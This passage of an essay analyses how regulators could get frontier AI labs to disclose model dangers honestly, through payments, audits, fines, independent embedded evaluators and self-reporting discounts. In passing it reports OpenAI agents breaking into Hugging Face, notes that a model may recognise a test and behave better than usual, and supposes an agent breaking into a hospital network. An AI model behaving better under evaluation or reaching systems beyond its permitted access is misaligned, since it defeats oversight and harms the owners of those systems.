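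Regulators could partly address this by paying only after the lab has fixed the problem. The public then doesn't pay for a danger that still exists, and a lab that creates one on purpose must pay to remove it. But this doesn't reward labs that prevented the danger in the first place, and a lab could still profit from creating a problem that is cheap to fix.

Large rewards can also backfire when every report is true. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can prove its model is dangerous and a rival that is deciding whether to speed up its own research. A public warning helps defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to the rival that the lab is ahead. Labs with a valuable lead lose most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, under the smaller of two rewards, 18% of advanced labs with evidence of danger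 report it, compared with 28% of the others. The larger reward raises these shares to 33% and 50%. But the rival then speeds up after every warning instead of after 61% of them, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. Risk is lowest when the reward is about half the smaller one.

Ding chose those numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so a regulator can't use them to decide how much to pay. The mechanism is plausible, though. Ding notes that OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding also models a possible remedy, a confidential channel with the same reward that lets labs warn defenders without alerting the rival. With this channel, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six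 times as large.

### When one lie requires another

A lab that admits its model is dangerous also advertises what the model can do. For example, a model that can break into networks is probably good at finding their weak points for the people who defend them, so a lab that hides the model's ability to attack networks may have to play down its usefulness in defending them.

Economists call such opposing pulls countervailing incentives. They removed the rent of the lab with the large permanent safety team, and Armstrong and Sappington's Finding 2 gives the general condition. Let Δc be the gap in unit cost between the two types, ΔF the gap in fixed cost, and Q_L and Q_H the amounts that the regulator would ask of the low-unit-cost and high-unit-cost types if it knew which was which. Neither type earns a rent if

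$$\Delta c \, Q_H \ \le\ \Delta F \ \le\ \Delta c \, Q_L$$

For that lab, the limits were 12 and 16. The type with low unit costs earns a rent below the lower limit, and the other type earns one above the upper limit. Armstrong and Sappington trace all three cases to one principle. The regulator can avoid paying rent only if each type does at least as well on the terms meant for it as the other type would do on those terms. A firm that is more profitable than the other type on every set of terms can always gain by hiding that fact.

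The same three cases appear when a lab can gain from admitting danger. Suppose a danger report brings the lab benefits worth B, which might be a research subsidy, prestige, or new rules that burden its rivals more than itself. The lab with the dangerous model now needs a payment of only 100 − B, and the lab with the safe model stays honest as long as the payment is no more than 120 − B:

$$100 - B \ \le\ R \ \le\ 120 - B$$

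If B is $40 million, the regulator can pay $60 million instead of $100 million. If B is $110 million, it need not pay anything, because the benefits are large enough to make a dangerous lab report honestly but too small to tempt a safe lab to raise a false alarm. If B is $150 million, the regulator would have to charge labs between $30 million and $50 million to report a danger, or safe labs would raise false alarms. Governments are unlikely to try that, and if a regulator overestimated B, the fee would deter dangerous labs from reporting.

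A regulator shouldn't count on being in the middle case, because B is hard to measure and the lab can often escape the dilemma. It can claim that its model is powerful and that its safeguards work, which pleases both investors and regulators. The lab then has to hide only how weak the safeguards are, and it would gain little prestige by admitting that.

### Do labs exaggerate danger or hide it?

Critics have accused AI labs of exaggerating risks, Anthropic most of all. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch their systems. Ding reports that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and a security expert told Crilly that Anthropic's warnings were pure hype. When both labs issued broader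 warnings that September, AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarms, but with motives unclear* (2026) suggested that they might be motivated by money and by political goals before the US midterm elections.

These are arguments about motive, and one of them comes from a competitor. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the whole idea in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that the labs' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control.

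Alexander makes a good case that the leaders believe what they say about AI in general. But a regulator worries about whether a lab's report on a particular model is accurate, and even a sincere lab could overstate one model's danger or understate another's.

Concealment is harder to document, since a lab that successfully hides a danger leaves no record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, records participants' concern that without legal protection for disclosure, companies and others may have strong reasons to suppress information about risk. This is expert opinion rather than a count of cases. The evidence about landowners is firmer but comes from a different industry.

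Labs probably both exaggerate and conceal risks, but about different things. A lab loses little by giving a general warning about where AI is heading, and may gain influence over the rules, but admitting a flaw in a model it is about to sell may stop the launch. Regulators should therefore suspect exaggeration more in speeches and concealment more in reports on specific products, where V matters.

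### What this year's honesty costs next year

Suppose the lab plans a second model next year that uses the same training methods. If the regulator learns from a confession this year that these methods produce dangerous models, it will hold back the second model too, and it won't pay again because the lab will have nothing left to reveal. If the lab keeps quiet this year, it will still have its secret next year, when it can again gain $100 million by lying or demand that much for the truth. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that second $100 million is worth $90 million now, so the lab will want $190 million to confess this year.

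This is the ratchet effect, and it is stronger when one model's dangers are more likely to carry over to the next. If this year's report has an even chance of leading to a hold next year, the price is $145 million. If the danger was a one-off bug, the price stays at $100 million. Baron (1991), in *Information, Incentives, and Commitment in Regulatory Mechanisms*, finds the same pattern in utility pricing, where past costs should affect future prices only to the extent that they help predict future costs.

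Economists first studied the ratchet effect in centrally planned economies, where factory managers held back output so that planners would not raise their targets. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) model a productive firm that weighs what it loses now by looking unproductive against what it gains later. The firm reveals its productivity if hiding it costs enough now, and hides it if the cost is small. In between, it reveals its productivity only some of the time, so low output is evidence that a firm is unproductive but not proof. As long as larger bonuses make hiding costlier, the planner should set the first-year bonus at least as high as it would in a one-year relationship, and often higher.

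If the regulator offers R this year, a lab that stays silent gives up R − 100 now to keep a secret worth 90. At an offer of 150, the lab stays silent because it gives up only 50.

But paying $190 million creates the same problem as in the two-year cost example. A lab with a safe model could claim the model is dangerous, lose $120 million in sales, collect the $190 million and escape the regulator next year, perhaps by keeping its next model in-house. It would profit if escaping cost it less than $70 million in today's money.

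The problem is worse when danger comes in many degrees instead of two. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove that if a firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range and the regulator cannot commit to next year's terms, no first-year scheme will get every firm to reveal its exact efficiency. A firm loses very little by moving slightly away from its best choice, but its gain next year grows in direct proportion to the misstatement. If a misstatement of size d costs d²/2 now and earns 0.9d later, then a misstatement of 0.1 costs 0.005 and earns 0.09. Every firm therefore misstates its efficiency a little, and the scheme fails.

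A regulator in this position may do better to sort models into a few broad danger classes than to demand a precise score, because a lab would then have to tell a large lie to gain anything. Baron describes this as a way for regulators to limit their own opportunism, since they cannot exploit information they never receive. However, broad classes treat quite different models alike. That may be tolerable when regulating prices, but it is a serious drawback if the top class includes both models that could cause minor harm and models that could cause a catastrophe.

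The other solution is an agreement that partly binds both sides. In *Commitment and Fairness in a Dynamic Regulatory Relationship*, Baron and Besanko (1987) propose that the firm agree not to quit, provided that the regulator lets it at least break even given what it has revealed. They give an example in which both sides prefer this to a policy that is feasible without commitment. In the AI example, a safe lab that falsely claimed danger would have to undergo a second hold, bringing its losses to $228 million in today's money, so it would no longer lie for $190 million. But the regulator still has to pay the $190 million, and Baron points out that such large first-period payments leave the public worse off than full commitment would.

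### What a regulator can promise

To commit fully, a regulator would have to keep the same offer open every year and ignore what it had learned. Baron explains why governments can rarely do this. One government cannot bind the next, voters cannot bind themselves, and commissioners change. Courts generally hold private parties to their contracts, but when an agency changes its policy, they tend to review only whether it followed the right procedure. Legislatures may also forbid long promises. A US energy law limited automatic price adjustments for electric utilities to four years and required a review at least every two. In New Mexico, political pressure ended a scheme that adjusted one utility's rates automatically.

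Baron quotes the economist Roger Noll's warning that a regulatory bargain that leaves a firm with high profits exposes its designers to attack from anyone running for office. A scheme that paid a lab, say, $100 million because its model was dangerous would be even easier to attack and hard to defend in an election campaign.

Some constraints make it harder for governments to break their word to the companies they regulate. A new law has to get through both chambers of Congress and past the president, and agencies must support policy changes with evidence on the record. The US Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution entitles regulated utilities to a fair return on their assets. AI labs have no such guarantee, so they have less reason than a power company to trust a regulator's promises.

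No regulator should also promise to ignore a lab's disclosure that its model is dangerous. Baron quotes Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, two economists of regulation, who wrote that a commission's promise not to use what it learns would be "plainly irresponsible even if it were credible". They were writing about utilities, where ignoring a disclosure means letting a company keep some extra profit. A regulator that promised to ignore a dangerous model would be risking people's safety, and labs would be right to doubt that it would keep its word after an accident.

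A regulator can more credibly promise to pay for restrictions than to refrain from imposing them. It could also make that promise depend less on its own later good faith by setting the money aside at the start. In the two-year example, it would pay the lab $100 million on disclosure and put another $90 million in an independent account, which the lab would collect next year if it stayed under regulation. An honest lab with a dangerous model would get the full $190 million. A safe lab that claimed danger and then left would get $100 million for a hold that cost it $120 million. A later government would find such a contract harder to undo than a policy statement, but the contract could not stop private parties from suing over what the lab had disclosed.

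## Audits and penalties in place of payment

A regulator that sometimes catches lies can pay less for the truth. Take again the lab whose model can break into networks, which gains V = $100 million by passing the model off as safe. Suppose the regulator audits some of the models that labs report as safe, and let p be the chance that it catches a lie. A lab that it catches must accept the three-month hold and add the safeguards after all, so it loses the whole of V. It also pays a fine, F. Lying therefore brings the lab V with probability 1 − p and costs it F with probability p, and the least payment that keeps it honest is

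$$R = \max\big(0,\ (1-p)V - pF\big)$$

Once lying loses money on average, the regulator need not pay anything. That happens when p reaches

$$p^* = \frac{V}{V+F}$$

If the regulator catches 30% of lies and the fine is $1 million, the maximum per violation under California's frontier AI law, R is $69.7 million. Nearly all of the $30.3 million saving comes from the sales a caught lab loses. With a $100 million fine, R falls to $40 million.

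Even rare audits can make a scheme work when payment alone would fail. Payment alone fails, for example, when V is $125 million and safe labs will claim danger for any payment above $120 million. With a fine of $100 million, the regulator needs to catch only one lie in 45 to lower the necessary payment to $120 million.

### When checking costs less than paying

To compare the two approaches, suppose for illustration that 20% of models are dangerous, that an audit costs $10 million and always finds the danger, and that each dollar of rent costs society 30 cents through the taxes that fund it. If the regulator never audits, it pays $100 million in rent for one model in five, which costs society an average of $6 million per model. If it relies on audits, it has to check only "safe" reports, which honest labs file for four models in five.

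| Fine for lying ($ millions) | Share of "safe" reports to audit | Cost of audits per model ($ millions) | Cost of paying instead ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7.9 | 6 |
| 33 | 75% | 6.0 | 6 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.0 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.7 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 6 |

With a $100 million fine, auditing is cheaper. With a $1 million fine, the regulator has to audit almost every "safe" report, and paying is cheaper. Mixing the two never helps in this example, because each extra audit costs the same and saves the same amount of rent. The regulator should either do no audits or do just enough to stop paying. If d is the share of models that are dangerous, λ the social cost of a dollar of rent and k the cost of an audit, auditing wins when

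$$d\lambda(V+F) > (1-d)k$$

The regulator audits safe models and pays labs to disclose dangerous ones, so paying looks better when few models are dangerous. If only one model in ten is dangerous, paying costs $3 million per model and auditing costs $4.5 million, even with a $100 million fine. But paying looks much worse when labs have more to gain by lying. If V is $1 billion and 20% of models are dangerous, paying costs $60 million per model, while auditing every "safe" report costs only $8 million.

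This comparison makes payment look better than it is, because it ignores how payment weakens a lab's incentive to avoid building dangerous models. Under audits, an honest lab bears the full $130 million cost of a dangerous model, while payment covers most of that cost. If payment made labs careless enough to raise the share of dangerous models from 20% to 30%, it would cost $9 million per model, more than auditing with the $1 million fine, even before counting the extra delays and accidents.

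### Why the regulator can check rarely

The bottom rows of the table follow a rule that the economist Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Checks use up resources, while a fine only moves money from one party to another, so the state should set fines high and check rarely. *The Fairness of Sanctions* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) illustrates this with a driver whose double parking does $10 of harm. If the state could fine the driver $10,000, it would need to catch only about one offender in a thousand.

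Later economists asked which reports to check. In Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), a borrower knows how much a project earned, and the lender has to pay to find out. If the lender must either always or never check a given report, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower pays a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only when the borrower reports earning too little to pay it. An AI regulator should likewise check the reports that benefit the lab, which are the "safe" ones. Baron and Besanko applied the idea to a monopoly with secret costs in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984). Their regulator audits the firm when it reports high costs, and imposes the largest penalty it can if the actual costs turn out suspiciously low.

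Townsend also noticed that checking reports at random can work better than always checking them. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png explain why in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989). If the regulator checks every "safe" report and the penalty is large, a lab that lies does much worse than an honest one, so the regulator could skip some checks and still keep labs honest.

Mookherjee and Png also recommend rewarding anyone an audit shows to be honest, as do Kim Border and Joel Sobel in *Samurai Accountant* (1987). That could help an AI regulator whose fines are too small. Suppose it charges $50 million to every lab that reports "safe", audits about half of them, and pays $101 million to each lab whose model passes. A lab with a safe model breaks even on average. A lab that lies loses its $50 million whether or not the regulator audits it, so a $1 million fine now deters as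 well as a $100 million fine did. But the labs must be able to afford the charge, and lawmakers would have to accept large payments to companies only for telling the truth.

A regulator must commit to audits, just as it must commit to payments. If the threat of audits works, every lab is honest and the audits find nothing, so someone will propose cutting them. Suppose catching a hidden danger is worth $500 million to the public. A regulator that decides case by case will spend $10 million on an audit only if it thinks at least 2% of "safe" reports are false, so some labs will go on lying. A law that fixes the number of audits in advance avoids this problem.

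### What limits the penalty

A fine cannot exceed what the lab owns. This limit matters more when the lab has more to gain from lying. If a lab expects a model to give it a commercial lead worth $20 billion when its lie goes undetected, and can lose at most $10 billion when caught, the regulator must catch at least two lies out of three to make lying unprofitable.

People also object to fines that seem out of proportion to the offence. Polinsky and Shavell count the public's discomfort with unfair fines as a cost when they calculate the best fine. In their example, an act does $1,000 of harm, the state catches 15% of offenders, and people consider $1,500 the fairest fine. The best fine would be $6,667 if only deterrence mattered, but the discomfort lowers it to $3,946. A lower fine may require more checks. If the public will tolerate a fine of only $100 for double parking, for example, the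 state must catch one driver in ten. A lower fine may also justify fewer checks, because each one deters less. Fairness probably limits fines less for AI labs, since concealing a serious danger is much worse than double parking.

Mistaken audits are a better reason for limiting the fine. Suppose an audit wrongly labels a safe model dangerous 5% of the time, and the lab then faces both the hold and the fine. With a $100 million fine and audits of half the "safe" reports, an honest lab expects to lose about $5 million. With a $10 billion fine and audits of 1%, the expected loss is still about $5 million, but one honest lab in 2,000 pays $10 billion even though its report was true. Courts would resist that, and a lab that could not survive such a loss might leave the market.

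Catastrophes are the hardest case for penalties, because a lab worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that labs will discount their liability for catastrophes because they know they will be "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay what a court awards. Compulsory insurance would add little to what a lab could pay. Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the insurance on a single commercial aircraft.

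But the penalty for lying only has to make the lie unprofitable, not match the damage from a catastrophe, and the regulator can impose it before anything goes wrong. The regulator can also use penalties other than fines. Thomas proposes an industry body, under government supervision, that could suspend a model or bar a lab from operating, as a similar body does with American stockbrokers. In the running example, a six-month suspension would cost the lab $240 million in sales. Adding this to a $1 million fine would cut the share of lies that the regulator must catch from 99% to 29%.

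The limit on a firm's losses also determines how far a regulator can rely on imperfect evidence. In *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006) study a regulator that never audits but sees a public signal related to the firm's private information, such as how often its equipment fails. The regulator can vary the payment with the signal so that, on average, honest firms break even and dishonest ones lose money.

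In the earlier two-cost example, a low-cost lab gained $12 million by claiming high costs on the full-information terms. Suppose a public signal is "bad" for 80% of high-cost labs and 40% of low-cost ones. If a lab claims high costs, the regulator adds $6 million to its payment when the signal is bad and subtracts $24 million when the signal is good. A high-cost lab breaks even on average. A low-cost lab that claims high costs loses $12 million on average, which cancels its gain from lying, so the regulator pays no rent. If the lab can lose no more than $10 million, however, the regulator has to shrink both adjustments in proportion, and the rent is $7 million.

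### Audits that miss the danger

The figures so far are for audits that always find a danger if there is one. If audits find it only half the time, the regulator must audit twice as often to catch the same share of lies. With a $100 million fine, it has to audit every "safe" report instead of half of them, which raises the cost from $4 million to $8 million per model. That is more than it would cost to pay labs for honest disclosure. With a $1 million fine, it would have to audit 198% of reports, which is impossible. Auditing each lab twice helps only if the second audit can find what the first one missed.

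At the $100 million fine, auditing beats paying only if each audit finds the danger at least two-thirds of the time. Until recently, outside audits probably caught some important risks much less often than that. Outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, also points out that testing a model alone cannot reveal risks that depend on how the company monitors it and responds to worrying behavior. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. A second audit of the same kind would probably miss the same danger.

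### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a lab's systems and the lab's own.

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

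In its first assessment, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. That is roughly half a person-year, which would cost well under the $10 million in the example. If a $1 million audit could reliably find a dangerous model, auditing would be better than paying for disclosure, even with a $1 million fine. But a full safety audit covers much more than research speed, and few people are qualified to do it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

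The assessment uncovered uncertainty that readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known about. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which matched the public wording, but added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the lab's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

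The public still has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which makes it harder for a lab to hide bad news by claiming confidentiality. A government auditor who could see everything would have less need for that right.

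OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the six-week project described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and read the models' raw reasoning, but it may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

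Apollo has more time, with six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

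An evaluator is most likely to learn what it has failed to ask about by talking with staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

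These arrangements should make dangers easier to find where evaluators look. They do less to deter a lab that wants to hide a danger, because the lab chooses the evaluators and largely decides what they may examine. METR has more latitude than most evaluators because it can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but p could still be high for that run and zero for a project outside the agreement. The evaluators also cannot impose fines, so a lab they catch faces only reputational damage and whatever action a government decides to take. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on decisions.

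### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a lab for income has a reason to overlook the lab's problems. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR and Transluce accept no payment from the labs for their embedded work, but the labs cover the computing costs, and both evaluators need the labs' permission to return.

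The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

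Under the new system, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations.

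The old auditors reported at most about one violation in eight. If AI audits were that poor, a regulator that checked every "safe" report would still need a fine of about $700 million to keep the lab in the running example honest without payment. So if labs hire their own auditors, the loss of deterrence could far outweigh the savings in public spending.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much. They are harder to copy for AI because a second team of evaluators would need the same access to the lab as the first, whereas another engineer can recheck a chimney with a probe. A regulator could still assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the labs, which would at least stop a lab from replacing an evaluator for finding problems.

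### Fines and the decision to look

An audit can catch a lab that lies about a danger it knows of, but a lab may also avoid finding out. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, model a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can act only once the product is on sale. If the regulator knows the harm, it can fine the firm or ban the product. If it doesn't, it can investigate, and the law may also let it ban the product without proof of harm.

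Figueroa and colleagues prove that if the rules lead this regulator to act efficiently, the firm has no reason to investigate. When the expected harm is less than the product's total value, the regulator allows the product unless it has evidence of serious harm, so evidence can only bring the firm a fine or a ban. When the expected harm is greater, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, so a firm might hope to save its product by showing that the harm is tolerable. But the regulator will investigate properly only if the fines take the firm's entire profit, which leaves the firm nothing to gain. The result covers fines, bans and investigation budgets together, so it is stronger than a result about fines alone.

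Lawmakers can get the firm to investigate if they accept a less efficient regulator. This works only if the expected harm exceeds the product's benefit to consumers and the regulator can ban the product without proof. Lawmakers then limit the fines and the regulator's investigation budget, so that the firm's best chance of avoiding a ban is to produce its own evidence. In one numerical example, the product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the firm, and the expected harm is 2.46. Under the best available rules, the firm devotes 46% of its resources to investigating, close to the ideal 50%, but the regulator's own investigation finds the harm only 45% of the time, when 64% would be ideal. If the expected harm is 1.49, weakening the regulator isn't worth it, and the firm does no investigating even though the ideal is 40%.

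Competition can make this worse. In another example, a firm without rivals devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigating harm. Two firms competing for the whole market devote nothing to it if a small difference in development effort is likely to decide the winner. If luck matters more, each firm investigates somewhat, and together they may discover more than a single firm would. Frontier labs seem closer to the case where small differences decide the winner, since they worry a great deal about delays of a few weeks.

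The model fits AI imperfectly. It concerns products that are hard to change, such as asbestos, whereas a lab can add safeguards. It also assumes that whatever the firm finds becomes public. Figueroa and colleagues expect that a regulator would be more cautious if firms could hide their findings, but they cannot tell whether firms would then investigate more or less. The basic problem probably still applies, since a lab gains little by looking for a danger if it can expect only a penalty for finding one. A law can reduce this problem by requiring specific tests and fining labs that skip them, because an auditor can more easily check whether a lab ran a test than whether its AI model is safe. The law can also penalize a lab less for a danger that the lab finds and reports itself.

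## Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Many laws punish offenders less if they report themselves. In the United States, a driver who leaves an accident without reporting it usually commits a separate crime, and federal sentencing guidelines prescribe harsher punishment for organisations that did not report their offences. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much less a firm should pay if it reports itself.

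Suppose a lab has skipped a safety test that the law requires. The regulator has a 25% chance of finding out and would then fine the lab $40 million, so the lab expects to lose $10 million by staying silent. If the regulator will settle for $10 million with any lab that confesses, the lab does at least as well by confessing. In general, the penalty for a lab that reports itself should be

$$r = pF$$

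where p is again the chance of getting caught and F the fine.

The lower penalty doesn't make skipping the test more attractive. A lab that skips it pays $10 million if it confesses and $10 million on average if it stays silent, so it still gains only if skipping the test saves it more than $10 million.

The regulator saves money because it no longer has to check the labs that confess. Suppose labs release 100 models a year and skip the test on 20 of them, and that an audit costs $10 million. Without confessions, the regulator has to audit 25 models to catch a quarter of the violations. If labs confess to all 20, it only has to audit a quarter of the other 80 models, or 20, which saves $50 million. It still collects $200 million a year in penalties, the same as it could expect before. The regulator must still commit to those 20 audits, even though they will find no violations.

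Kaplow and Shavell prove that, if confessions cost nothing to process, a regulator who relies on random checks can always get the same behavior for less money by offering lower penalties to firms that report themselves. The result also holds when harm depends partly on luck, as when a firm takes precautions against leaks and reports the ones that happen anyway. Arun Malik, whom they credit with analyzing self-reporting independently, studied pollution of that kind in a 1993 article.

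A certain penalty is also easier to bear than the risk of a larger one. A small developer that could not survive a $40 million fine may prefer to pay $12 million for certain, so the regulator could charge it more than pF and still get a confession. The law can also threaten executives with prison for concealment while imprisoning few of them, because those with something to hide will confess. The threat of prison helps when a penalty cap keeps fines low.

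Confessions are more valuable to the regulator when audits are poor. If an audit has a 50% chance of missing a violation, the regulator must audit twice as many firms to keep p, the chance of catching a violation, at 25%. Each confession then saves half an audit on average instead of a quarter.

### Confessing to something smaller

A lab that skipped the test could claim that it only ran the test late. If the penalty is $4 million for a late test and $10 million for a skipped one, the lab saves $6 million by confessing to the lesser fault. The regulator therefore has to check some of the labs that confess. Kaplow and Shavell show that it should check those that report fault i with probability

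$$p_i = \frac{r_{\max} - r_i}{F - r_i}$$

where r_i is the penalty for confessing to that fault, r_max is the penalty for confessing to the worst one, and F is the most that a lab can be made to pay in total.

A lab caught in this lie would pay another $36 million on top of the $4 million, so a one-in-six chance of being checked is enough to cancel the $6 million it hoped to save. The regulator still checks a quarter of the labs that report nothing. It never needs to check a lab that admits to skipping the test, because that lab has nothing worse to hide. The lower the penalty for a late test, the more often the regulator must check labs that report one. If the penalty is zero, it must check them as often as it checks labs that report nothing.

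This assumes that the regulator knows what the worst fault is, and an AI regulator may not. A lab that admits to skipping a test on one model might be hiding another model that the regulator has never heard of, so the regulator should probably check even the most serious confessions occasionally.

### When the report itself is costly

So far, the lab that confesses loses only the penalty. It may also face a delayed release and lawsuits from customers, which could cost it far more. Suppose these cost D, and that the lab bears the same cost if the regulator catches it. Confessing then costs r + D and silence costs p(F + D) on average, so the most that the regulator can charge is

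$$r = p(F + D) - D$$

If delay and lawsuits cost $30 million, r is 0.25 × 70 − 30, or −$12.5 million. Even if the regulator waives the whole fine, the lab will stay silent unless the regulator also pays it $12.5 million. This is the audit payment formula again, with D as the lab's gain from a successful lie.

| Cost of delay and lawsuits ($ millions) | Highest penalty at which the lab confesses ($ millions) |
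|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 6.25 |
| 13.3 | 0 |
| 30 | −12.5 |
| 100 | −65 |

A lab that confesses and receives $12.5 million still loses $17.5 million overall, the same amount it would expect to lose by staying silent, so the payment doesn't weaken deterrence. The regulator could avoid paying by raising the fine from $40 million to $90 million, or by catching 43% of silent labs instead of 25%.

Confessions also cost the regulator money to process, which Kaplow and Shavell think helps explain why nobody asks drivers to report improper left turns. In the example, each confession spares the regulator a one-in-four chance of a $10 million audit, saving $2.5 million on average, but the regulator now has to collect a penalty from every violator instead of a quarter of them. Self-reporting therefore saves money as long as each case costs less than about $3.3 million to process, which should be true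 of serious faults at AI labs.

Investigators sometimes know what happened but not who was responsible, as when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and they can't tell whose agent it was. A confession would end the search, and the discount for confessing should depend on how much investigators already know. If the fine is $40 million and there are no other costs, a lab that comes forward when investigators have a 10% chance of tracing the agent should pay $4 million. If it waits until the chance is 80%, it should pay $32 million. A lab that expects the evidence to accumulate therefore has a good reason to report early, when its report is most useful.

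Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small to persuade firms to confess. They added that some firms underestimate the risk of getting caught or don't know that they have broken a rule, and that others have good reason to think they are safe. A lab that knows it has only a 5% chance of getting caught and fined $40 million expects to lose $2 million by staying silent, so it won't settle for $10 million.

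### Fixing the problem and policing employees

The size of the discount also affects how soon a firm repairs the damage. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) summarizes the work of the economist Robert Innes, who pointed out that firms have too little reason to clean up a violation before the regulator finds it. Innes proposed basing the fine on how much the firm had spent on cleanup before the regulator caught it.

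Suppose, leaving aside delay and lawsuits, that a fault costs the lab $8 million to fix and does $20 million of harm to other people if nobody fixes it. A lab that stays silent pays for the repair only if the regulator catches it, which happens one time in four. It therefore expects to lose $12 million, made up of a $10 million expected fine and $2 million in expected repairs. If a lab that confesses has to fix the fault at once, the regulator can charge it at most $4 million on top of the repair without making confession worse than silence. With that charge, the lab is no worse off and the fault always gets fixed. On average, this costs the lab an extra $6 million in repairs and prevents $15 million of harm.

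The regulator could also get a silent lab to fix the fault. It would have to cut the fine from $40 million to $16 million for any lab that had already fixed the fault when it got caught. The lab would then lose $12 million on average whether it fixed the fault at once or waited. But the regulator would still not know about most faults, so it couldn't check the repairs or warn other labs.

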